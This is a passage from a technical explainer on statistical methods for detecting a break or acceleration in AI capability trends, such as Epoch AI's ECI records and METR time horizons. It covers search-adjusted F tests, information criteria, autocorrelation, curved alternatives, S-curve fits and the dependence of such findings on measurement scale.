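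Muggeo's iterative method also has trouble with so few points. Starting from April 1, 2024, a week before the best-fitting break date, the basic procedure moves to July 2024, then back to October 2023, and then to a date years after the data end. Each step moves a few models from one line to the other, which shifts the crossing point by months. Muggeo describes a case where the algorithm keeps alternating between two solutions, and suggests taking shorter steps. The residual sum of squares also has a second, much shallower local minimum in early 2022, where growth slows. With one break and 17 models, a grid search takes almost no time and avoids both problems.

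### What the date can say about causes

The best-fitting date for the bend, April 8, 2024, is one day before OpenAI released the version of GPT-4 Turbo in the data, mostly because of the arithmetic of the fit. GPT-4 Turbo scored about two points below the line. Delaying the bend lowers the line at that point and improves the fit until the bend reaches the model's release date. Any further delay lowers the line only for later models, and for most of them that doesn't improve the fit. The best-fitting date would therefore fall just before GPT-4 Turbo's release whatever had caused the faster growth.

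Epoch AI said more cautiously that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, five months after the best-fitting break date. One could conclude that they came too late to be the cause, especially since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024, were already on the faster segment.

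The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Placing the bend on the day of OpenAI's release gives a residual sum of squares of 159 and slopes of 9.1 and 16.8 points a year, almost the same ratio as before. That date is about three weeks outside Epoch AI's bootstrap interval but just inside the one from Hansen's method. That interval also includes the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so supporters of several explanations could each find a suitable date in it. When Epoch AI applied its method to METR's time horizons, it found a bend in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

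Requiring the segments to meet can also shift the estimated date of the break. If a new kind of model raises scores at once and also improves faster from then on, the later line starts above the earlier one. A fitted line that cannot jump has to make up the difference by bending sooner. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis shows how large this effect could be. It fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning record-setters, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. When OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before that release. An early bend is thus compatible with a sudden change in September 2024.

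That analysis sorts models by type instead of estimating a break date. It counts everything up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and everything later as reasoning. This tests the proposed explanation more directly than a search through dates, but the result depends on how the analyst sorts the models. The labels also cover more than one change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that within the same few months developers began to use more computing power when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Even an exact break date could not separate the effects of these changes.

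## Testing for a break whose date was found in the data

The bent line's better fit is evidence that growth changed only if the improvement is larger than scatter around an unbroken trend would usually produce. The improvement required depends on whether the analyst chose the break date before or after looking at the data.

### A date fixed in advance: the Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line without a break and another with a break at the chosen date, then compares their residual sums of squares:

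$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_0 - \text{RSS}_1)/q}{\text{RSS}_1/(n-k)}.$$

Here $\text{RSS}_0$ comes from the unbroken line and $\text{RSS}_1$ from the line with the break. There are $n$ points, the break adds $q$ coefficients, and the line with the break has $k$ coefficients in total. The numerator is the improvement per added coefficient, and the denominator is the variance of the remaining scatter. For two separate lines, $q$ is 2 and $k$ is 4, and *Single Changepoint Procedures* (Lund and Shi, 2025) gives this version for climate data. For a bent line whose segments meet, $q$ is 1 and $k$ is 3. If there is no break and the errors are independent and normally distributed, $F$ is close to 1 on average and follows a known distribution.

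Suppose an analyst had decided, before any scores came out, to test for a bend on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Bending the line on that day reduces the residual sum of squares of the 17 ECI records from 237 to 159. This gives an $F$ of 78/(159/14), or 6.9, on 1 and 14 degrees of freedom (the $q$ and $n-k$ of the formula). Scatter alone would produce a value at least that large about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). This p-value is valid only if the scores played no part in the choice of date, which is hard to guarantee, since many people think of September 2024 because reasoning models went on to score so well.

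### What a search does to the test

An analyst with no date in mind can run the Chow test at many dates and look for the largest $F$. Jaffe and Sherburn ran such a scan on TasteVal's results. The usual critical values do not apply to the largest $F$, because they are calculated for a single test, and the largest of many is more likely to be high by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data and are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

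Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured the effect of choosing the break date from the data, using United States output from 1948 to 1987. Economists had proposed that the trend in output broke at some point, perhaps with the oil shock of the early 1970s. Christiano generated 1,000 artificial series similar to the real one but without a break, and computed $F$ at 154 dates in each. The largest $F$ exceeded 3.1, the usual 5% critical value, in 98% of the artificial series. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% required a critical value of 10.2.

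The largest $F$ in the real data was 6.14, for the first quarter of 1950. The usual table gives it a p-value of 0.003, which most economists would have taken as strong evidence of a break. More than 40% of the artificial series without a break had a largest $F$ at least that high.

The critical value rises from 3.1 to 10.2 for two reasons. The usual table is inaccurate for a series like GNP, so Christiano needed a critical value of 5.5 even for one date fixed in advance near the middle of the sample. Searching for the date accounts for the rise from 5.5 to 10.2. Restricting the search helped only partly. When it covered just 1973 to 1978, with critical values corrected for everything except the search, a 5% test still found false breaks in up to 20% of the series.

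An analyst who looks at a chart and picks the date where the line seems to bend has also searched the data, even if they then run only one test. The same is true if they take the date from a colleague who has looked at the chart. Christiano points out that a researcher may honestly report having examined only a few dates, when those dates were suggested by someone who had examined all of them. An analyst who can't say how the date was chosen should therefore assume a search over the whole series.

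### Quandt, Davies, Andrews, and Bai and Perron

In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed computing the test statistic at every candidate date and using the largest value. Nobody then knew the distribution of this maximum when there is no break, so analysts could not tell how large it had to be to count as evidence of one.

Robert Davies explained the difficulty in papers of 1977 and 1987. In the bent line, the break date $d$ matters only if the change in slope $c$ is not zero. If there is no break, every value of $d$ gives the same straight line, so the data contain no information about it. Standard theory assumes that estimates approach true values as data accumulate, but here $d$ has no true value, and its estimate falls wherever the noise looks most like a bend. Davies derived an upper limit for the p-value of the maximum. The limit is higher when the statistic varies more from one candidate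 date to the next, because the search then has more distinct chances to find a large value in noise.

In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the maximum for large samples, which turned Quandt's idea into the test now called sup-F ("sup" is short for supremum, the largest value). *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) recalculated the critical values with 100,000 simulations and corrected a mistake in the original table. For tests of eight coefficients, the old values gave a false-positive rate of 8.4% instead of the intended 5%.

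Like a grid search, the sup-F test leaves out candidate dates near the ends of the series, a practice called trimming. Lund and Shi explain that without trimming, the maximum F statistic grows without limit as the sample gets larger, so no fixed critical value would work. The less an analyst trims, the higher the critical value must be. When one coefficient may change, Andrews gives critical values of 8.68 for trimming 15% at each end, 9.11 for 10% and 9.71 for 5%.

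Trimming makes these tests less useful for tracking AI, because people mostly want to know about the latest models. Trimming a tenth of the ECI series from each end prevents the test from placing a break in the last five months.

In papers published in 1998 and 2003, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their algorithm finds the dates that give the smallest residual sum of squares, without trying every combination. The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, using critical values that allow for the search. Bai and Perron also provide a test of no breaks against any number up to a chosen maximum. This last test is useful when growth speeds up and later slows down again, because a test for a single break can miss both changes. Each segment must contain a minimum share of the data, often 15%. For the 17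 ECI records, that minimum would be three models, which is far too few to estimate a slope, so the method is better suited to longer series such as training compute.

### Critical values for a series with a trend

Andrews's table does not apply directly to a chart of AI progress. The theory behind it assumes that the explanatory variables are stationary, which means they fluctuate around a fixed level in a stable way. In a trend line the explanatory variable is time, which only rises. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, notes that the distribution of the test changes when the variables are not stationary.

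Lund and Shi calculated critical values for trends, including the first published value for a bend whose segments meet. The table gives several 5% critical values on the scale of $F$. The first four rows are for large samples and for searches that omit a tenth of the data at each end.

| What can change | Series | Date fixed in advance | Date searched for | Source of searched value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
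| One coefficient | No trend | 3.8 | 9.1 | Andrews |
| Two coefficients | No trend | 3.0 | 6.1 | Andrews |
| Slope only, segments meet | Trend | 3.8 | 6.6 | Lund and Shi |
| Slope and level | Trend | 3.0 | 6.7 | Lund and Shi |
| Slope and level | US GNP, 158 quarters | 3.1 | 10.2 | Christiano |

Andrews's critical values are too high for a bend in a trend (9.1 instead of 6.6) and slightly too low for two separate lines (6.1 instead of 6.7). A bend needs the smaller correction because neighbouring dates give nearly the same $F$, so even a search over 5,000 dates is equivalent to only a few different tests.

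### The test applied to the ECI records

At the best date, April 8, 2024, the bent line leaves a residual sum of squares of 138. An analyst who treated that date as known in advance would calculate

$$F = \frac{237 - 138}{138/14} \approx 10.0,$$

with a p-value of about 0.007. That is too small because Epoch AI chose the date as the best of 5,000 candidates. The value of 6.6 from the table is not the right comparison either, since it assumes many evenly spaced observations, and ECI has 17 clustered ones.

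The general solution is to simulate the search on data without a break:

1. Fit a straight line to the real series and keep the residuals.
2. Create an artificial series at the same 17 dates by adding random errors to the line. They can be residuals drawn at random or normal random numbers with the same spread.
3. Search the artificial series for its best bend in exactly the same way and record the largest $F$.
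4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest $F$ is at least 10.0.

This is a different bootstrap from the one Epoch AI used for its confidence intervals. Epoch AI also reports that the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled sets of records, and the lower BIC, a stricter criterion, in about 80%. Epoch AI drew those sets from the real data, so they contain any bend in that data, including one produced by chance. These percentages measure how much the result depends on particular models, whereas a significance test requires artificial series generated from an unbroken trend.

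For independent, normally distributed errors, the p-value can also be bounded without simulation. Davies later adapted the upper limit to regressions with few observations, and for 17 points and a bent line it is

$$p \;\le\; P(F_{1,14} \ge F) + \frac{L}{\pi}\left(1 + \frac{F}{14}\right)^{-13/2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary p-value, and the second corrects for the search. The part of the bend term that a straight line cannot fit is a vector that turns as the candidate date moves across the search range, and $L$ is the total angle it turns through, in radians. If the analyst considers only one date, $L$ is zero and the second term disappears. For the ECI release dates, $L$ is about 2.5 if the search omits the first and last tenth of the time span, and about 3.7 if it omits the first and last tenth of the models. The upper limit on the p-value is then 0.03 or 0.04, about five times the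 p-value for a known date.

The same formula gives this series a 5% critical value between 8.4 and 9.4 when the break date is found by searching the data, compared with 4.6 when the date is fixed. The acceleration in ECI therefore passes the stricter test narrowly, and only if the errors are independent.

Selecting the records changes the pattern of errors, and the formula above doesn't account for this. A full simulation would generate scores for all 149 models, pick out the records in each artificial set and then search for a bend.

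### AIC, BIC and the price of a break date

Epoch AI used AIC instead of an $F$ test. The AIC was 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the bent one. An AIC difference of $\Delta$ corresponds to an evidence ratio of $e^{\Delta/2}$, which Epoch AI gives as 13.5 in favour of the bend. This ratio compares how well the two lines could be expected to predict new data from the same source, and should not be read as the odds that a break occurred.

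The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with $\ln n$, which is 2.8 for 17 points. The BIC is 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one, a difference that Epoch AI converts into a ratio of 5.7 in favor of the bend. BIC's slightly larger penalty makes the preference for the bend considerably weaker than it is under AIC.

AIC was also derived for large samples. When there are few points per parameter, it is too lenient towards complicated models, and statisticians usually recommend a corrected version:

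$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n - K - 1}.$$

Here $K$ counts every estimated quantity, including the error variance, so it is three for the straight line and five for the bent one. Epoch AI left out the variance. Including it doesn't affect a comparison by AIC, because it adds 2 to both scores, but it does affect a comparison by AICc, because the correction grows faster than $K$. With the variance included, the straight line has an AIC of 50.8 and a correction of 1.8, for a total of 52.6. The bent line has an AIC of 45.6 and a correction of 5.5, for a total of 51.1. The evidence ratio falls from 13.5 under AIC to about 2 under AICc.

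Even AICc treats the break date as an ordinary parameter. Fitting an ordinary coefficient to pure noise reduces the misfit, measured as $n \ln \text{RSS}$, by about 1 on average. AIC adds a penalty of 2, of which 1 offsets this reduction and 1 accounts for the matching increase in misfit when the line predicts new data. Fitting a break date to noise can reduce the misfit by more, because the analyst can choose the date at which chance makes the two sides look most different. *The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis* (2015) attributes what it calls a "catastrophic failure" of AIC to the data containing almost no information about where a break is when it is small or absent. According to the review *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), choosing the number of breaks by AIC often gives far too many. The review describes a modified BIC that Zhang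 and Siegmund designed for such problems.

*Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) derives a penalty of 6 for each break date where the line jumps, three times the usual penalty for a parameter. Applying the same penalty to Epoch AI's bend would raise its AIC to 47.6 and make the evidence ratio 1.8, even without the small-sample correction. That penalty is probably too large for segments that meet. In large samples, the 5% threshold is 6.0 for two ordinary parameters and 6.6 for a slope change with a searched date, so searching for the date of a bend raises the threshold only a little more than adding an ordinary parameter would. With 17 points, the small-sample correction matters more than that difference.

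Davies's limit also gives an upper bound on how often each rule would falsely find a bend in 17 points from a straight trend, again assuming independent errors. Each row has two percentages, one for each way of trimming.

| Rule | Smallest $F$ that counts as a bend | False-positive rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Lower AIC | 3.7 | 25% or 33% |
| $F$ test at 5%, ignoring the search | 4.6 | 18% or 23% |
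| Lower BIC | 5.5 | 13% or 17% |
| Lower AICc | 7.9 | 6% or 8% |

The ECI records, with an $F$ of 10.0, satisfy all four. But a lower AIC for the bent line is weak evidence by itself, since up to a third of series in which nothing changed could also show it. For a series this short, AICc comes closest to a proper test.

### How often a rule based on the slope ratio gives false alarms

Ho and colleagues used a different rule to detect accelerations. It fits a bent line to the record-setting models, estimates the break date, and reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold. They tested the rule on artificial data for which they knew the answer. In a typical run, 600 models appear over ten years, each has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and capabilities improve steadily until a chosen date, then twice as fast. The program receives only the benchmark scores, so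 it must reconstruct the capabilities before looking for a bend.

With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, the rule found a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

This speed came with a high false positive rate. When Ho and colleagues ran the rule on data without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They called the method "ad hoc" and recommended it only for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence would then have to confirm. For better reliability, they suggested methods from time-series analysis and sequential testing.

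A false-positive rate of 38% makes an alarm hard to interpret. Suppose a real doubling is under way in 10 of every 100 checks and the rule catches all 10. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 checks, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real.

The rule's main weakness is that a slope ratio doesn't reflect how uncertain the slopes are. Soon after a candidate break date, the later slope is estimated from only a few models and can easily be twice the earlier one by chance. A searched $F$ test would require a larger change in that situation, because it measures the improvement in fit relative to the scatter.

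A fixed threshold can also hide how close a result came to meeting it. On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. Adding models from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7. Neither ratio counts as an acceleration under their rule, and Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.85 would not have counted either.

Repeating a test whenever a new model comes out adds another search, this time over the end of the series. Climate researchers face the same problem with each new month of temperatures. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, tested for faster warming in 432 overlapping periods, all starting in 1970 and each ending a month later than the last. Without a correction for the repeated testing, NASA's record appeared to show acceleration from March 2016.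 With the correction, the first significant result came in the period ending in September 2023. Two of the study's five temperature records never reached significance after correction.

### Small samples miss real breaks

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a break that exists. It depends on the size of the change relative to the standard error of the estimated change, which is large for a bend. Given the scatter of the ECI records, the standard error for a bend in April 2024 is about 2.3 points a year. The best-fitting change of 7.1 points a year is about three standard errors, which is roughly the critical value for a test that searches for the break date.

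If growth had doubled from the earlier 8.3 points a year, a test that searches for the break date in 17 such records would detect the change about three times in four. If growth had risen by 40%, as Epoch AI found for METR's time horizons, the test would detect it about one time in ten. Many accelerations that would matter to forecasters are therefore too small to detect reliably in a series like this, and finding no break is only weak evidence that growth stayed the same.

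Recent breaks are even harder to detect. For a bend six months before the end of the series, the standard error of the change in growth is about 6 points a year, so the test would miss even a tripling of growth more than half the time.

The global temperature record shows how large or long-lasting a change has to be for these tests to detect it. Lund and Shi searched the years from 1850 to 2023 for a bend and found one around 1970, where the warming rate rose about tenfold. Their statistic, roughly the square root of $F$, was 18.8 against a critical value of 2.7. They then searched the more than fifty annual values since 1970 and found no significant further change. Vera-Valdés used monthly data up to 2025, adjusted for El Niño and the solar cycle, and found significant acceleration in three of five records. Lund and Shi's failure to find a further change therefore probably reflected low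 power, at least in part.

Analysts can increase the test's power by waiting for more AI models, reducing measurement error, or fixing the break date in advance, which allows a lower critical value. Lowering the threshold without fixing the date also detects more real breaks, but it produces more false positives.

### Correlated errors look like breaks

All the critical values for trends given above, except Christiano's, assume that each model's deviation from the line is independent of its neighbours'. If deviations persist, a series can stay above its trend for a year and below it for the next, and a bent line will fit that pattern well. Searching for the break date worsens the problem because it picks the date where these deviations most resemble a change of slope. Lund and Shi warn that their tests often lead to wrong conclusions when analysts ignore such correlation.

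Christiano tried an extreme case in which every shock to GNP has a permanent effect, so the series never returns to its old trend. The critical value adjusted for the date search rose from 10.2 to 12.7. An analyst using the ordinary table would have found a significant break in almost every artificial series, though none contained one.

Milder correlation also raises critical values. For the temperature records, Vera-Valdés simulated series with the same month-to-month dependence as the real residuals. Even without a search for the break date, the 5% critical value rose from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.5. To preserve this dependence when correcting for repeated tests, Vera-Valdés used a block bootstrap that randomly flips the signs of the residuals in blocks of ten consecutive months. Flipping each month separately would have destroyed the correlation and made the critical values too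 low.

The errors for record-setting AI models are probably correlated too. In the ECI series, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is about 0.5 around the straight line and 0.2 around the bent one. The 0.5 is hard to interpret because a real bend would also leave long runs of residuals on the same side of a straight line. The 0.2 is uncertain because 17 points are too few to distinguish a true correlation of zero from one of 0.5.

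As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.2 makes the variance of an estimated slope change about 1.5 times what the standard formula gives. That would reduce the $F$ for the ECI bend from 10.0 to 6.7. After allowing for the search, the p-value would be about 0.1, so the bend would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. A block bootstrap is the usual way to estimate the size of the correction, but the models are so few and so unevenly spaced in time that there are hardly any blocks to resample.

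## Telling a bend from a jump or a curve

A significant sup-F test shows that a single straight line does not fit the series, but not that growth changed at a particular date. Growth may have been speeding up gradually the whole time. Vera-Valdés proved, in the paper on global temperatures, that if the true trend curves smoothly upwards, the probability of a significant result approaches one as the series gets longer.

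### Break tests on a smooth curve

Take a quantity that equals the square of the year number, from year 0 to year 9. It has no noise, and no event ever disturbs it. One straight line through the ten values has a slope of 9 and a residual sum of squares of 528. Splitting the series in the middle and fitting a separate line to each half gives a much closer fit:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
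|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 |
| Two fitted lines | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 37 | 51 | 65 | 79 |
| Residual | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The slopes are 4 and 14, a ratio of 3.5, and the residual sum of squares falls to 28. That gives an $F$ of 53.6, far above the critical values for a searched date. An analyst would report a large acceleration between years 4 and 5, though nothing special happened then.

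Any upward curve has the same effect. Its later part is steeper than its earlier part, so no single slope can be close to both, and two lines always remove some share $\rho$ of the squared error. For two separate lines, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{n-4}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Vera-Valdés shows that on a curved trend $\rho$ stays above a fixed minimum however long the series gets, so $F$ grows roughly in proportion to $n$. In the example, extending the series from 10 years to 20 hardly changes $\rho$ (95% and 94%) but raises $F$ from 54 to 125. When the true trend is straight, $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so $F$ stays bounded. The proof covers trends that follow any power of time above 1, and $t \log t$, which curves more gently than all of them.

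The residuals in the table suggest the curve, since in each half the values lie above the line at the ends and below it in the middle. But none is larger than 2, in a series that rises by 81, so ordinary scatter would easily hide the pattern. The estimated date can be a better clue. On a quadratic, the best split always falls in the middle of the data, so with twenty years of squares it moves to between years 9 and 10. The estimated date of a real break should instead stabilize as data accumulate.

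An analyst can also test for curvature directly, without searching for a break date, by adding a curved term to the straight line and checking whether its coefficient differs from zero. Vera-Valdés tried $t \log t$, $t^2$ and a version that estimates the power from the data. The first two are nearly the same test, because their curved terms have a correlation of 0.97 once the linear part is removed. Both fit all five temperature records much better than a constant rate of warming, but the data are not enough to tell which curve is right. By 2050 the $t \log t$ curve implies warming of about 0.27 to 0.31 °C per decade and the quadratic 0.35 to 0.42, yet their 95% bands overlap throughout.

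The capability data are ambiguous in the same way. Adding a $t^2$ term to the straight line through the 17 ECI records reduces the residual sum of squares from 237 to 180, which gives an $F$ of 4.5 and a p-value just above 0.05 if the errors are independent. The fitted curve gradually steepens from 6 points a year to 16. The line with a bend in April 2024 fits better, with a residual sum of squares of 138, but needs an extra parameter. AICc, which penalizes extra parameters, is about equal for the two, at 51.1 for the bend and 51.4 for the curve. Within the data, the curve and the bent line are always less than two points apart, which is less than the typical distance of a model's score from either. By November 2026 the curve reaches 171 and the bent line 169, so even Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 hardly helps to choose between them.

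### Eight curves and four measures of capability

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested which of eight curves best predicted data not used to fit them. In the equations below, $y$ is either the score or the logarithm of the time horizon, and $t$ is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Equation | How the slope changes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | It differs between the two groups, and the level can jump |
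| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one break if BIC favours it | It changes at an estimated date |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | It rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | It rises at a pace that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | It rises by the same percentage each year |
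| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | It rises without limit as $t$ approaches $t_0$ |

Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures. The first two were ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and METR's time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI built from several sets of competition and research-level problems, using a method similar to ECI's. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

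To check whether the choice of models mattered, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. One used record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a best score for every day, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The last method prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

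Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For ECI, it first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions missed the later scores. It then repeated this, adding one observation each time, until the data ran out. The first windows ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Fitting the noise in old data gives a flexible curve no advantage in this test, because only errors on later data count. Epoch AI measured these errors over several periods, from the next observation alone to a full year, but decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over six months.

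With so few models, one release could decide the ranking, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation each time or, for the daily data, a continuous tenth of the series. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repeats as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

On ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. It gave reasoning models a one-off jump and a slope roughly two to three times as steep. But several of the upward curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

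This is better evidence of faster progress than a single break test on 17 records, but weaker evidence about the form the change took. The split line uses Epoch AI's classification of which models reason, which the smooth curves don't use. The idea of splitting the models that way also came after reasoning models had done well. Cross-validation keeps later data out of the fitted slopes, but it can't prevent those data from influencing which curves are compared. The three measures are also not independent, since they cover many of the same models, and ECI and the mathematics index share benchmarks.

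WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual restrictions may explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But the series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison had little power to detect a break.

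Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend more on judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. That result shows low ability on such tasks, but measuring how fast it is improving would take repeated tests of the same kind.

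### The S-curve hypothesis

Most of Epoch AI's candidates were straight or curved upwards, so its comparison left little room for a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well. They took the 15 models that METR classed as state-of-the-art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to their time horizons:

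$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows afterwards. In the best fit, that point falls on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Ge and colleagues built a second model that multiplies a system's basic ability by a factor for reasoning to get its horizon. If each follows its own S-curve, a new technology can sustain rapid growth after an older one levels off. The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024 for basic ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. This model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. They also fitted the same product with exponentials and with splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) instead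 of S-curves.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, splines | 512 | 23 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve's small error is less impressive than it seems. All the errors are measured on the models used to fit the curves, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two. The S-curve was also fitted to minimise the same error that the table reports. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so that a given percentage error counts equally for old and new models. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models count the most. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the squared error, while overestimating a one-minute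 horizon tenfold adds 81. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

Later measurements provide a fairer test. METR's best horizons around the first inflection date were 1 hour and 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July, as reported by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The curve's ceiling is twice its height on that date, so it must be somewhere between three and four hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the next models from METR's data file:

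| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

The first two intervals include values below the ceiling, but the third lies entirely above it. The forecast fails even after allowing for possible errors in the human task times. When METR adjusted for these and also left out the public tasks, its lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours and 9 minutes. Ge and colleagues did not include Opus 4.5, although METR had published a horizon for it in December 2025, seven weeks before their paper appeared.

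There has been less time to test the second model, but its plateau also looks too low. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, the best horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to about six hours in June 2026. In the model, basic ability and the reasoning factor can each at most double after their inflection points, so the ceiling would be at most about 25 hours. By November, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, as Faisal reported. METR had changed its task set by then, so the comparison is not exact, but there was no sign of the predicted flattening.

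Ge and colleagues are still right that a good exponential fit cannot rule out a later plateau. Well below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10% lower than the exponential it started on, and at the inflection point it is lower by a factor of two. The 95% intervals in the table extend about a factor of two or more on either side, so a slowdown could be well under way before it was detectable in the horizons. One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves is that small differences in the early points can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

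### Dependence on the vertical scale

The inflection point also depends on the vertical axis. An S-curve plotted in minutes on a linear axis speeds up until June 2025 and then slows. The same curve slows from the start on a logarithmic axis, because each doubling takes longer than the last. An analyst therefore has to specify the scale before asking whether progress has accelerated.

Any change of scale that keeps all the values in the same order, called a monotone change, can create or remove an acceleration:

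| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | Speeds up |
| Square root | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Steady |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | Slows down |

If $g$ converts the old scale into the new one, the slope becomes

$$\frac{d\,g(y)}{dt} = g'(y)\,\frac{dy}{dt}.$$

The factor $g'(y)$ depends on the level the series has reached, so late growth looks faster on a scale that stretches high scores and slower on one that squeezes them.

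At a sharp bend, rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio is the same on every smooth scale. Analysts cannot measure the ratio at that moment because they need years of data on each side to estimate the slopes, and during those years the models climb through different parts of the scale. On ECI, the models before the April 2024 bend score between 104 and 127, and those after it score between 127 and 154. If a point in the upper range represented only 54% as much progress as a point in the lower range, the slope ratio would fall from 1.85 to 1 and the fitted trend would be straight.

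Critics of capability indices argue that the data don't guarantee such equal steps. ECI's formula assumes that expected scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve as capability rises, and that assumption determines the spacing of the models. If each benchmark could instead have its own rising curve, an analyst could stretch or squeeze the capability scale in any way, adjust the benchmark curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The data would then determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

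Time horizons have a natural unit, but neither hours nor doublings are obviously the right measure of how much better a model is. The horizon rose by 7 hours from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than it had risen across all earlier models. That increase is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5's.

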